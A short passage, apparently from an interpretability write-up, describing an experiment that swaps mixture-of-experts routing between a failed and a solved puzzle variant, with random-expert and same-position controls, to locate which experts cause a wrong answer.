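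The researcher could then replace the experts that the failed version shares with the original puzzle with those used in the solved version. This should correct the answer more often than substituting random experts or experts from an unrelated problem that the model also solved. If the researcher makes the same replacement in the original puzzle, but only at tokens that do not distinguish the two puzzles, the model should still answer it correctly. If the failed and solved versions already used the same experts, the researcher would have to examine the attention heads or the neurons inside those experts instead.
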